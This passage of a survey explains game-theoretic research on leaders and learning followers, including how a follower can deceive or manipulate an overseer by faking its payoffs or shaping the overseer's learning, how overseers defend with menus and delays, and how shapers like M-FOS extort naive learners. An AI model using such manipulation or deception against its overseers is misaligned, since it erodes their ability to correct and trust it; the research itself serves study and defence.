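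The typical damage is smaller than the worst case. In the random games that Gan, Xu and colleagues simulated, a leader that naively trusted its follower usually did almost as well as with an honest one. Gan, Guo and colleagues also found little loss from trusting the attacker in random security games. The loss became large when the possible attackers always included one with interests exactly opposed to the defender's, because all the others then had a reason to imitate that attacker.

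### What the follower has to know

In these results, the follower knows the leader's payoffs, but the leader doesn't know the follower's. An overseer might therefore hope to protect itself by keeping its objective private.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, show that this may not be enough. Their follower initially knows nothing about the leader's payoffs. It reports a set of false payoffs, learns the leader's optimal commitments against them, and tries another set. For instance, if it claims that one of its actions is always best for it, the leader's commitment reveals what the leader prefers to play against that action. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of reports the follower needs to find its best lie is polynomial in the size of the leader's payoff table.

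This result assumes that the leader treats every report as coming from somebody new and commits optimally each time. That is plausible for an online platform where one person can easily open many accounts, but less so for an overseer that knows it has been dealing with the same agent. The follower must also be able to ask whether a particular outcome is optimal for the leader. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when several outcomes are optimal and the follower sees only the one the leader chooses.

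### Committing to a menu

A leader can defend itself against lying followers by deciding in advance how it will use what it learns. It fixes a menu that lists a commitment for each type of follower, where a type is a full set of payoffs. The follower chooses which type to imitate, so the leader can design the menu to make lying unprofitable.

In the two-target example, suppose the defender knows that A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker. The defender could announce the following menu.

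| Attacker behaves as if A is worth | Guard on A | Guard on B | Target attacked | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 26% | A | 0.26 |
| 1 | 51% | 49% | B | 0.51 |

An attacker to whom A is really worth 3 gets 0.78 by being honest. If it pretends that A is worth 1, it has to attack B to keep up the pretense, and it gets only 0.51. The menu thus reduces the defender's loss to this attacker from 0.5 to 0.26, but the defender loses 0.01 more to an attacker to whom A really is worth 1.

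The adjustment has to depend on the type. Gan, Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a defender that always guards B one percentage point less than the learned optimum. This removes the attacker's reason to pretend that A is worth 1. But an honest attacker to whom A is worth 3 would then prefer B, and the defender would lose 0.76, which is worse than being deceived.

Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that with k types of follower, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best menu's value unless P = NP. A leader can already guarantee that much by designing the menu around a single type. The best menu can be found quickly if the leader requires honesty to be every type's best choice and may also randomise over the outcomes listed for each type. A follower posing as another type then can't be sure which response it will have to fake. For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues give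 a fast method that doesn't need this randomising.

These methods require a finite list of possible followers. An overseer that leaves the true type off its list loses the guarantee.

### Reacting slowly

A leader can also make lying less attractive by postponing the reward for it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a follower that discounts the future, so that a point earned k rounds from now is worth only γᵏ points today, for some γ below 1. The leader waits D rounds before it acts on any response. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a misleading response can gain the follower at most

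γᴰ / (1 − γ),

which is the discounted value of every round from the leader's reaction onwards. The follower will therefore never give up more than this amount to mislead the leader.

To keep the amount below ε, the leader needs a delay of about H ln(H/ε) rounds, where H = 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead the follower looks. For ε = 0.1, that is 47 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 691 rounds when γ is 0.99.

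In the two-by-two game, suppose γ is 0.9 and a single trial permanently fixes the leader's rule. Playing Left against plain Bottom lowers the follower's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 0.5 in every round once the leader reacts. If the leader reacts in the next round, those gains are worth 4.5 today, so the follower does better by lying. A delay of 16 rounds reduces their value to 0.93, which is too little to make up for the loss. But if the leader tries Top 49% of the time, playing Left lowers the follower's payoff by only 0.02, and the leader needs a delay of 53 rounds to make honesty worthwhile.

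Near the switching point, a follower still loses little by lying, so the leader's learning method has to tolerate some wrong answers there. Haghtalab and colleagues design such methods for security games, pricing, classifiers whose subjects adapt to them, and games with finitely many actions. In their security-game method, the leader runs one trial and then plays the best commitment it has found until the delay is over, so it loses little while waiting. With n targets and T rounds, the leader's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value grows roughly like n(log T + H), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

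The leader doesn't always need to know γ. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues run several copies of the method in parallel, each with twice the delay of the one before, and combine the conclusions that are consistent with one another.

The required delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so this defence fails against a follower that cares about the distant future as much as the present. Chen and colleagues point out that their own setting resembles the opposite case, in which the follower is more patient than the leader.

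### Who is really the leader

A follower that always plays Left in effect becomes the leader of the two-by-two game, because it has fixed its behaviour and the other side must respond. A difference in speed can also reverse the roles, without any deception, as the spam-filter example showed.

In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, the faster side makes many updates between the slower side's moves, so it nearly reaches its best response each time. A slower overseer can try slightly altered rules, measure its loss after the agents have adapted, and move towards the better rules. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the overseer's average loss then approaches that of its best commitment, if the agents are no-regret learners and the overseer's loss after they adapt is a convex function of the rule. A faster overseer only needs to keep retraining on the agents' latest behaviour, and the agents get the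 outcome they would choose as leaders.

In the two-by-two game, this reversal would reduce the overseer's payoff by 1.5 per round, because it always responds with Top and the follower can safely choose Left. But in some prediction problems, both sides do better when the agents lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for linear regression, in which the overseer predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The agents want high predictions and can shift their features by up to a distance B without changing the true outcome.

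An example with one feature shows the mechanism. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 before the agents shift it, and the true outcome equals the unshifted feature plus noise. The overseer predicts the outcome by multiplying the feature it sees by a weight θ. If the agents shift the feature by μ, the overseer's predictions rise by μθ, and the weight that minimises its squared error is 1/(1 + μ²).

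When the overseer leads, the agents take its weight as fixed and shift by the full B. The overseer expects this and chooses θ = 1/(1 + B²). When the agents lead, they know that a larger shift will make the overseer rely less on the feature. A shift of μ raises their predictions by μ/(1 + μ²), which is largest at μ = 1, so they shift no further than 1 even when B is larger. For B = 2, the two orders compare as follows.

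| | Overseer leads | Agents lead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' shift | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in the agents' predictions | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Overseer's loss beyond noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Both sides gain because the agents hold back and the overseer can keep using a feature that is still informative. If B is 1 or less, the agents use their whole budget in either case, so the order makes no difference.

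The result depends on the regression having no constant term. If it had one, the overseer could subtract a shift shared by all the agents, and the advantage of either order would disappear. The result also depends on treating the agents as a single player. A real individual could shift by 2 while everyone else stopped at 1, with almost no effect on the weight, so the agents would need some way to stop each other from shifting further.

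Zrnic and colleagues' other theorem concerns logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Only the agents with a negative outcome shift their features, as spammers would to get past a filter. Here too, neither side does worse when the agents lead. The theorem gives no conditions under which they do strictly better, but in simulations both sides gained when the agents had a large budget and positive outcomes were not too common. With a budget of 2, the gain was clear when 10% or 50% of the outcomes were positive, but there was none when 90% were.

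### Planning across updates

Imitative deception seems to require planning, because the follower has to accept a loss now to get a better rule later. The naive gradient learner never does this. When the leader tries Bottom, each update moves that learner towards Right, which is the honest response. With such a follower, the leader doesn't need delays or menus to prevent imitative deception, and a delay also slows the leader's own learning.

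The agents in Zrnic and colleagues' model need less foresight. When the overseer is slower, they only have to learn a good response to a rule that stays in place. When it is faster, they have to judge each move by what they earn after the overseer has reacted. They can do this by trial and error, without knowing how the overseer retrains or even that it does. But an agent that follows the gradient of its reward under the current weight would end up at a shift of 2 and earn 0.4 instead of 0.5, because that gradient always favours a larger shift.

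So a follower can benefit from the overseer's reactions without planning if its learning rule compares rewards over a long enough period. The same reasoning applies to deception. Suppose a follower replayed the whole two-by-two game many times, each time against a leader that had to learn the follower's preferences from scratch, and repeated whatever behaviour had brought the highest total reward. It could come to play Left throughout without planning to mislead the leader.

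If both sides plan, an overseer may be unable to reach its Stackelberg value by learning. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) let each player choose a learning method for the whole repeated game and look for equilibria, pairs of methods from which neither player would gain by switching. One player knows the payoffs and the other has only partial information. There is always an equilibrium that gives the informed player its Stackelberg value. But for some sets of possible games, no equilibrium gives the other player the Stackelberg value it could expect with full information.

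In those cases, either the informed player's behaviour never reveals enough about the game, or the uninformed player learns enough but can't exploit it, because the informed player would then switch to a method that prevented the learning. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that earlier results, in which an uninformed leader always learns to obtain the Stackelberg value, depend heavily on at least one side not responding optimally to the other's method.

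## Experiments that look one learning step ahead

A naive learner is the easiest agent to anticipate, because its next step follows directly from its present reward. In 2017, researchers began training agents that predict this step and adjust their own behaviour to change it. Most of the experiments use small games between two players with equal powers. Such an agent can lead a naive learner out of mutual defection, but when two of them play each other, both can end up worse off than if neither had looked ahead.

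### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method and named it LOLA. Write θ1 and θ2 for the parameters of the two players' policies, and V1 and V2 for their expected rewards. A naive learner raises V1(θ1, θ2) and treats θ2 as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2),

which is its reward after the other player has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the other player is naive and will take the step

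Δθ2 = η ∇θ2 V2(θ1, θ2),

where η is the other player's step size. This step depends on θ1, because the direction in which the second player improves depends on what the first player does. The LOLA agent can therefore change the step by changing its own policy.

When the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 · ∇θ2 V1(θ1, θ2).

The last term is positive when the other player is about to move in a direction that helps the LOLA agent, and negative when the move would hurt it. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this expression with respect to θ1. With δ as the LOLA agent's own step size, the update is

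θ1 ← θ1 + δ ∇θ1 V1 + δη (∇θ2 V1)ᵀ ∇θ1∇θ2 V2.

Without the last term, this would be naive learning. The mixed derivative ∇θ1∇θ2 V2 measures how a change in θ1 would alter the other player's step, and ∇θ2 V1 measures how a change in θ2 would affect the LOLA agent's return.

In the two-by-two game from the first section, the leader directly gains 1 for each unit increase in p, the probability of Top. But each unit increase in p also reduces the follower's next step towards Right by 2η, and each unit of that step is worth 2 to the leader. The shaping term is therefore −4η, and the total rate is 1 − 4η, as before.

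The same calculation works for other descriptions of a learner. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces θ2 with any state that changes by a known, differentiable rule, such as the other player's beliefs. A belief with a few components and a simple update formula is much easier to differentiate through than the parameters of a neural network.

### Results in two classic games

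Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in a repeated version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A policy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Most of them had learned something close to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The reported rate of tit-for-tat is 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. This rate can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, because the naive pairs would have averaged about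 −1.8 if a fifth of them had cooperated.

Foerster and colleagues report rewards but not cooperation rates for a LOLA agent playing a naive learner. The rates can be calculated from the rewards, because cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the other player's defection always lowers it by 2.

| First player | Second player | Rewards per round | Implied cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
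| Naive | Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | 1%, 1% |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28, −1.54 | 55%, 63% |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04, −1.04 | 96%, 96% |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14, −1.17 | 84%, 85% |

The LOLA agent gets the naive learner to cooperate in most rounds while cooperating somewhat less itself. Both do better than two naive learners would, though the LOLA agent gains more. A second-order LOLA agent expects to face a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner, and this lowers both players' rewards. Foerster and colleagues tested this in only one game, with one step size, but they take the result as an early sign that players have little reason to keep adding levels of anticipation.

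In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) is for both players to choose heads half the time. LOLA pairs reached it 98.8% of the time, and naive pairs never did. A naive learner drifts towards whichever side is winning and becomes predictable. A LOLA agent's update also accounts for how the other player would exploit that predictability in its next learning step.

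Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a tournament against four older learning algorithms. It earned the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies. The matching pennies result fits the theorems on constant-sum games, where a leader can gain little by steering a competent learner.

Foerster and colleagues also trained neural networks on the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. That figure fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its actions instead of reading its parameters.

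### Two shapers on a tandem

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a simple game in which LOLA backfires. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with efforts x and y. Each would like to pedal forwards, but the bicycle only moves smoothly if their efforts cancel out. Their losses, which they want to make small, are

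(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

Naive riders each follow the gradient of their own loss, which is 2(x + y) − 2 for both. They stop changing their efforts when x + y = 1. If they pedal equally, each has a loss of 0.

Now let both riders use LOLA with a step size of α. The first predicts that one more unit of x will reduce the other's next step by 2α. Since y adds to the first rider's loss at a rate of 2(x + y), it credits itself with a gain of 4α(x + y). The riders stop when

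2(x + y) − 2 − 4α(x + y) = 0,

so x + y = 1/(1 − 2α). For α = 0.1, the total effort is 1.25. If they pedal equally, each has a loss of about 0.31.

Letcher and colleagues report an even worse outcome for a slightly different version of LOLA. When Foerster and colleagues differentiated the expanded objective, they ignored the effect of θ1 on ∇θ2 V1. Letcher and colleagues include it, which changes the resting point to

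x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

At α = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the average loss in their 300 runs was 4/9, or about 0.44. In both versions, each rider pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off, a behaviour they call "arrogant".

The prediction is accurate if only one rider makes it. Suppose the first rider uses the original LOLA update and the second is naive, again with α = 0.1. Their total effort settles at about 1.11, but x keeps rising by 0.022 per step while y falls by the same amount. The LOLA rider's loss falls by 0.044 per step and the naive rider's loss rises by the same amount, without limit. The update that harms two shapers when both use it therefore lets a single shaper exploit a naive learner.

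### Repairing the predicted step

At x + y = 1, both riders' own gradients are zero but the shaping term isn't, so two LOLA agents that start there move away. Letcher and colleagues fix this with Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1. With p = 0, SOS becomes LookAhead, in which each agent responds to the other's predicted step without trying to influence it.

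SOS chooses a new p at every update. It limits the shaping term so that it can't reverse LookAhead's direction, and shrinks it towards zero when the players' own gradients become small. Suppose the riders are at x + y = 1.25, with the settings Letcher and colleagues used. LookAhead gives each rider a gradient of 0.4, so both ease off. The full shaping term would subtract 0.5, leaving a gradient of −0.1, and both would push harder. SOS keeps only 40% of the shaping term, which leaves a gradient of 0.2, so both still ease off.

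In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS brought the average loss back to 0. It also learned tit-for-tat about as reliably as LOLA. Letcher and colleagues prove that if SOS starts near a stable fixed point and takes small enough steps, it converges to that point. At a stable fixed point, every player's own gradient is zero and the surrounding gradients don't push the players away. The drawback is that an SOS agent gives up its influence as play settles, even if it is settling on a poor outcome. To avoid this in the prisoner's dilemma, they made the shaping fade only very close to a fixed point.

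Another possible cause of the tandem failure is that each LOLA agent predicts the other's learning wrongly, because it assumes the other is a naive learner when it is also using LOLA. Second-order LOLA has the same problem one level up, since each agent assumes the other is using first-order LOLA, and the predictions may never converge as the levels increase. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that in the tandem game with α = 1, the predicted step contains a term that doubles at every level.

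COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks for mutually accurate predictions directly. It trains two neural networks, f1 and f2, to produce updates that satisfy

f1 = −α ∇θ1 L1(θ1, θ2 + f2)
f2 = −α ∇θ2 L2(θ1 + f1, θ2),

where L1 and L2 are the players' losses. If both equations hold, each player takes exactly the step that the other expects.

But Willi and colleagues prove that consistent predictions can still drive players away from stable fixed points. In the tandem game at α = 0.1, the updates that solve the two equations settle at x + y = 1.17, where each player loses 0.20. Two LOLA agents that skip the first-order approximation settle at 1.31 and lose 0.41 each. Accurate predictions therefore halve the loss in this case, but both players still do worse than naive learners.

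COLA does make learning more robust to large steps. In the game where one player earns xy and the other −xy, LOLA and SOS diverge for every step size α above 1, while any linear solution to COLA's equations converges at every step size. But COLA takes a lot of computation, because it has to train its networks over a region of possible policies before the players start learning. It also needs both players' parameters and losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, its networks were much further from consistency than in the tandem game, and Willi and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

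Another weakness of LOLA, which doesn't depend on what the other player does, is that its result can change when the same policy is written with different parameters. Suppose the riders adjust u and v, where x = 2u and y = 2v. They have the same choices, with the same losses, as before, and naive learners still stop at x + y = 1. But a one-unit change in u has twice the effect of a one-unit change in x, which makes the predicted influence four times as strong. With α = 0.1, two LOLA agents using the original update stop at x + y = 5 and lose 20 each, compared with 0.31 before.

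*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA reliably learned tit-for-tat when it adjusted the five cooperation probabilities through a standard set of parameters, but it failed completely after an invertible change to those parameters. The paper's method, POLA, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. Each player looks for a new policy that does well against the other's updated policy, with a penalty for moving far from its current behaviour, and assumes the other player updates the same way.

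The exact version of POLA gives the same result however the policy is parameterised. The practical version only approximates this, but it kept most of its success after the change that made LOLA fail. POLA agents also cooperated much more consistently than LOLA agents when their policies were neural networks that could remember the whole game. Unlike LOLA in the Coin Game, POLA did nearly as well with an estimated model of the other player as with direct access to its parameters. Its main drawback is the computation it needs, because it usually has to simulate many games for each update.

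### Shaping without a simulated update

A player can influence what another player learns without calculating how the other's parameters will change. If the first player defects whenever the second does, it lowers the long-run reward the second can expect from defecting, so a reward-seeking learner will defect less often.

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, base their method on this effect. They assume that the other player chooses each action with a probability that rises with that action's expected long-run reward, according to a fixed formula. A LOQA agent estimates how its own choices change those rewards, and therefore the other player's probabilities. It learns these estimates from games the two have already played, so it needs neither second derivatives nor simulated learning steps.

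The saving is clear in larger versions of the Coin Game, where a player needs more moves to retaliate. Aghajohari and colleagues' strict standard required agents to cooperate with each other and resist an agent that always defects. All three LOQA runs met it on every grid up to six squares wide. No run of POLA, or of the meta-learning method M-FOS, met it on a grid wider than three squares. On the smallest grid, training took two hours with LOQA and eight with POLA. However, LOQA handles only a limited set of discrete actions, and it can't shape an agent whose choices don't follow the assumed formula.

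Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify the calculation further. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the player's average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to the player's own advantage, A1. Advantage Alignment replaces A1 with

A1 + βγ H A2,

where A2 is the other player's advantage, H is the discounted sum of the first player's past advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping.

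Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action would raise the first player's payoff by 0.5 and lower the other player's by 1. If past play has gone well for the first player, with H = 2, the weight is 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, and training makes the selfish action less likely. If past play has gone badly, with H = −2, the weight is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, and training makes it more likely. The first player thus learns what is essentially tit-for-tat, without anyone having programmed it.

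Duque and colleagues show that LOLA and LOQA, like Advantage Alignment, multiply the two players' advantages, although the result for LOLA requires an idealised parameterisation. They also prove that the extra term in Advantage Alignment vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it can't push players away from one. But mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the term doesn't push players who are both already defecting towards cooperation.

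The most demanding test of Advantage Alignment had seven players harvesting apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and no other method averaged more than 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably have scored lower.

Advantage Alignment also takes little enough compute to use with language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on three social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with neutral action labels. Ordinary reinforcement learning made all of them greedy, though language models tend to start out cooperative. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and retaliated against greedy players.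 A naive learner that trained against one of these models, after the model's own training had stopped, found no way to exploit it and moved towards cooperation instead.

LOLA only needs the matrix of mixed derivatives multiplied by a vector, which standard software can compute without constructing the matrix. Piche and colleagues rule out LOLA for language models on the grounds that its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, but this would be true only if it had to construct the full matrix. Noise is a more serious obstacle, since second derivatives are hard to estimate accurately from sampled conversations. Advantage Alignment avoids second derivatives but needs access to the other agent's rewards, though only during training.

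### How well the results hold up

Most of these results come from the researchers who designed the methods. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce several methods before entering them in a tournament against their own method. They excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which failed the reproduction checks. This weakens the case for the two methods most likely to scale, though it doesn't show that the published results are wrong.

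LOLA and POLA took part, using opponent models fitted to observed actions. In each game, the worst entrant scored 0 and the best scored 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA scored 0.66 and POLA 0.39, both well above the naive learner's 0.15.

In Chicken, each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, and both do badly if neither gives way. The naive learner scored 0.87, ahead of LOLA at 0.69 and POLA at less than 0.01. Going straight works against a learner that soon gives way, but it leads to a crash if the other player has learned to do the same. Willi and colleagues had already seen similar crashes when the assumed steps were large, both between SOS agents and between agents using LOLA's first-order approximation, while COLA agents swerved.

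### From equal players to an overseer

An overseer training a naive agent is like a LOLA player facing a naive learner, and the experiments suggest that it can gain a lot by predicting even one learning step. The cooperation between two LOLA agents is weaker evidence about this relationship. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, attribute such cooperation to each side's vulnerability to extortion by the other. An overseer that sets the rules may face no comparable threat from its agent. Nothing in the method would then push the overseer towards a fair outcome, and the tandem game with only one shaper shows how one-sided the result can become.

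An overseer also has a different kind of influence. The players in these games affect each other through their moves, which have immediate consequences for their own rewards. An overseer's reward r affects its aim W only through learning, so LOLA's ordinary gradient term is zero and the whole update consists of the predicted effect on the agent's next step:

r ← r + δη (∇θ W)ᵀ ∇r∇θ U.

If the reward is a weighted sum of several components, this rule raises the weight on each component whose gradient points in a similar direction to W's. But the overseer has to know how W changes with the agent's parameters, and a developer that could measure this easily and accurately could usually train the agent on W directly. Looking ahead is more useful when W is impractical to measure throughout training, or when the overseer can set incentives but can't choose what the agent optimises.

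Overseers also differ in their access to agents' parameters. A company training its own model can read every parameter, but a bank has to estimate applicants' responses from their behaviour. LOLA lost much of its benefit in the Coin Game when it had to make such estimates. LOQA and Advantage Alignment don't need the other agent's parameters, but they do need its rewards or a good estimate of them. A bank knows only roughly what a loan is worth to an applicant, and it may know even less about how hard it is for the applicant to raise a credit score.

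A known learning rate is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the two-by-two game, a leader using LOLA moves towards Top if it assumes that η is below 0.25 and towards Bottom if it assumes a higher value. A leader that assumes 0.3 when the true value is 0.1 therefore moves towards Bottom instead of Top. This mistake helps it, because one step of 0.3 has the same effect as three steps of 0.1, and the leader needed to look three steps ahead. Willi and colleagues found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Every method they tested learned to defect when the assumed step was 0.03, while COLA and some others did much better with larger steps. In practice, researchers often tune η to get good results, and it need not match how fast the other player learns. Large models also commonly train with optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter, so they have no single learning rate that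 an overseer could use.

The one-step horizon is probably the most serious limitation for an overseer. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists it among LOLA's main weaknesses, along with the need to know the learning rule and the noise in the higher derivatives. Training a large model takes many small steps, and an overseer's rule may have a negligible effect on any one of them. If η were 0.001 in the two-by-two game, the leader would have to look more than 250 steps ahead before it saw any reason to move towards Bottom. The same problem arises in the programming experiments described earlier, where predicting only the next update could have made the reward look harmless while hard-coded answers were still rare.

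## Experiments that learn from whole learning runs

A shaper can look more than one step ahead without a model of how the other player learns. It repeats the other player's whole learning process many times and keeps the behaviour that earns the most over the full run. In small games this exploits naive learners far more than LOLA does, and researchers have also made it work with a small language model.

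### The meta-game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind, M-FOS. It treats the other player's learning as part of a larger game, the meta-game, in which each turn is a whole episode of the ordinary repeated game. At the start of a turn, M-FOS receives as input the policies that both players used in the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next one. Its reward is its return from that episode. The other player then updates its policy by its usual learning rule. After 100 episodes the run ends, and a new one begins with random policies.

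Write θ1 and θ2 for the two players' policies and V1 for the shaper's return from an episode. M-FOS looks for the way of choosing θ1 that maximises the sum of V1(θ1, θ2) over the run, where after each episode

θ2 ← f(θ1, θ2).

Here f is the other player's learning rule. LOLA has to differentiate through this rule, but M-FOS only has to run it, so M-FOS can use any general method for maximising long-run reward. Lu and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the most successful.

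In M-FOS's matrix games, a policy is five probabilities, so a small network can take both players' policies as input and output the next policy. In larger games, M-FOS can't access the other player's parameters and uses records of past play instead.

### Head-to-head scores

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each of several learners. One of these, M-MAML, learns only a good starting policy and then takes ordinary gradient steps. The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies have the same payoffs as before. In Chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Each cell lists M-FOS's average reward first.

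| Opponent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | 0.19, −0.19 | −0.94, 0.87 |
| M-MAML | −0.67, −1.86 | 0.22, −0.22 | 0.86, −1.08 |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | 0, 0 | −0.01, −0.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scores higher than −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against every opponent except itself. Its score against the naive learner implies that M-FOS cooperated in about 40% of rounds and the naive learner in about 95%.

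The table makes the method look slightly better than it is, because each cell shows the better of the two optimisers. PPO produced the −0.51 against the naive learner, while the genetic algorithm scored −0.75. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm found the exploitative strategy, whereas the PPO version and LOLA cooperated, scoring about −1.03 each.

M-FOS does badly against LOLA in Chicken. After a single update, LOLA usually goes straight with high probability, and M-FOS, which starts each run from a random policy, can then only swerve. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS also learn its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. Only crashes have a negative total, so the two must still have crashed in about one round out of 200 to reach a combined score of −1. Two LOLA agents playing each other do much worse, averaging −85.96 each.

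### How a naive learner is led into extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, an extortion strategy ties the two players' payoffs together so that both gain when the victim cooperates more, but the extortioner gains several times as much. Lu and colleagues credit Press and Dyson (2012) with discovering such strategies.

Suppose the extortioner chooses its next move as follows.

| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
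|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Let the other player cooperate at random in a fraction y of rounds. The extortioner then settles at cooperating in 5y/7 of them, and the average payoffs are

extortioner: −2 + 9y/7, other player: −2 + 3y/7.

Raising y always helps the extortioner's opponent, so a naive learner in that position keeps raising it until it cooperates every time. The learner then gets −1.57 and the extortioner gets −0.71. Both would get −2 under mutual defection, so the extortioner has gained exactly three times as much as the learner. The learner could respond by defecting until the extortioner offered better terms, but this would lower its payoff at first, which a naive learner never accepts.

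M-FOS found a strategy much like this when Lu and colleagues matched it with an opponent that computes a best response to M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line. The most a fixed strategy could average against such an opponent is −0.5, the Stackelberg value of the repeated game. If it averaged more, the opponent would get less than −2 and would do better to defect throughout.

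A slow learner can end up worse off than that, as the naive learner did, with −2.14. Suppose the learner from the example starts at y = 1 and changes y by 0.1 times its gradient after each episode. The shaper defects for one whole episode, earning 0 while the learner earns −3. The learner's gradient is now −1, so y falls to 0.9. In the next episode the shaper plays tit-for-tat, both earn −1.1, and the gradient of +1 brings y back to 1. If the shaper keeps alternating, it averages −0.55 and the learner averages −2.05. Each update would have helped against the policy the learner has just faced, but the shaper switches policies before the next episode. M-FOS learned a similar routine. It plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner is cooperative enough, then switches back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection.

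### Larger games and their cost

M-FOS is hard to train on bigger problems because it uses one network to play and another to steer the first between episodes. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced the pair with a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Their method, Shaper, keeps this memory between episodes and clears it only when the whole learning run ends. It can therefore retaliate within an episode and detect how the other player is changing between episodes.

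Khan and colleagues tested the value of that longer memory by having the opponent stop learning after two episodes, which had never happened in training. An opponent that no longer learns can't be shaped, so the best policy is to exploit whatever it now does. Shaper switched to doing this and averaged −0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory between episodes. Against ordinary naive learners in that game, Shaper scored −0.1 and its opponents −2.8, which means they cooperated almost all the time while Shaper defected in about nine rounds out of ten.

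The larger games take place on a grid. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player sees only part of the grid and collects "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs based on the mix of coins each holds. A player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins counts as cooperating with 25% probability.

| First player (second is a naive learner) | First player's reward per episode | Naive learner's reward |
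|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Here shaping made both sides about four times better off. Shaper influenced the learner mainly by limiting what it could try. In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, so the learner could collect little except cooperate coins. The learner got rewarded while holding those and came to prefer them.

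The Coin Game from the LOLA experiments turned out to be a poor test. Lu and colleagues had reported M-FOS scoring 44.26 there against a naive learner's −24.62. But Khan and colleagues found that an experienced shaper can win by reaching every coin first, so that a beginner never gets the rewards it needs to learn. The players' positions also reveal a lot about their recent moves. Two players standing on a square with a coin have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so even a player without memory can tell when to retaliate.

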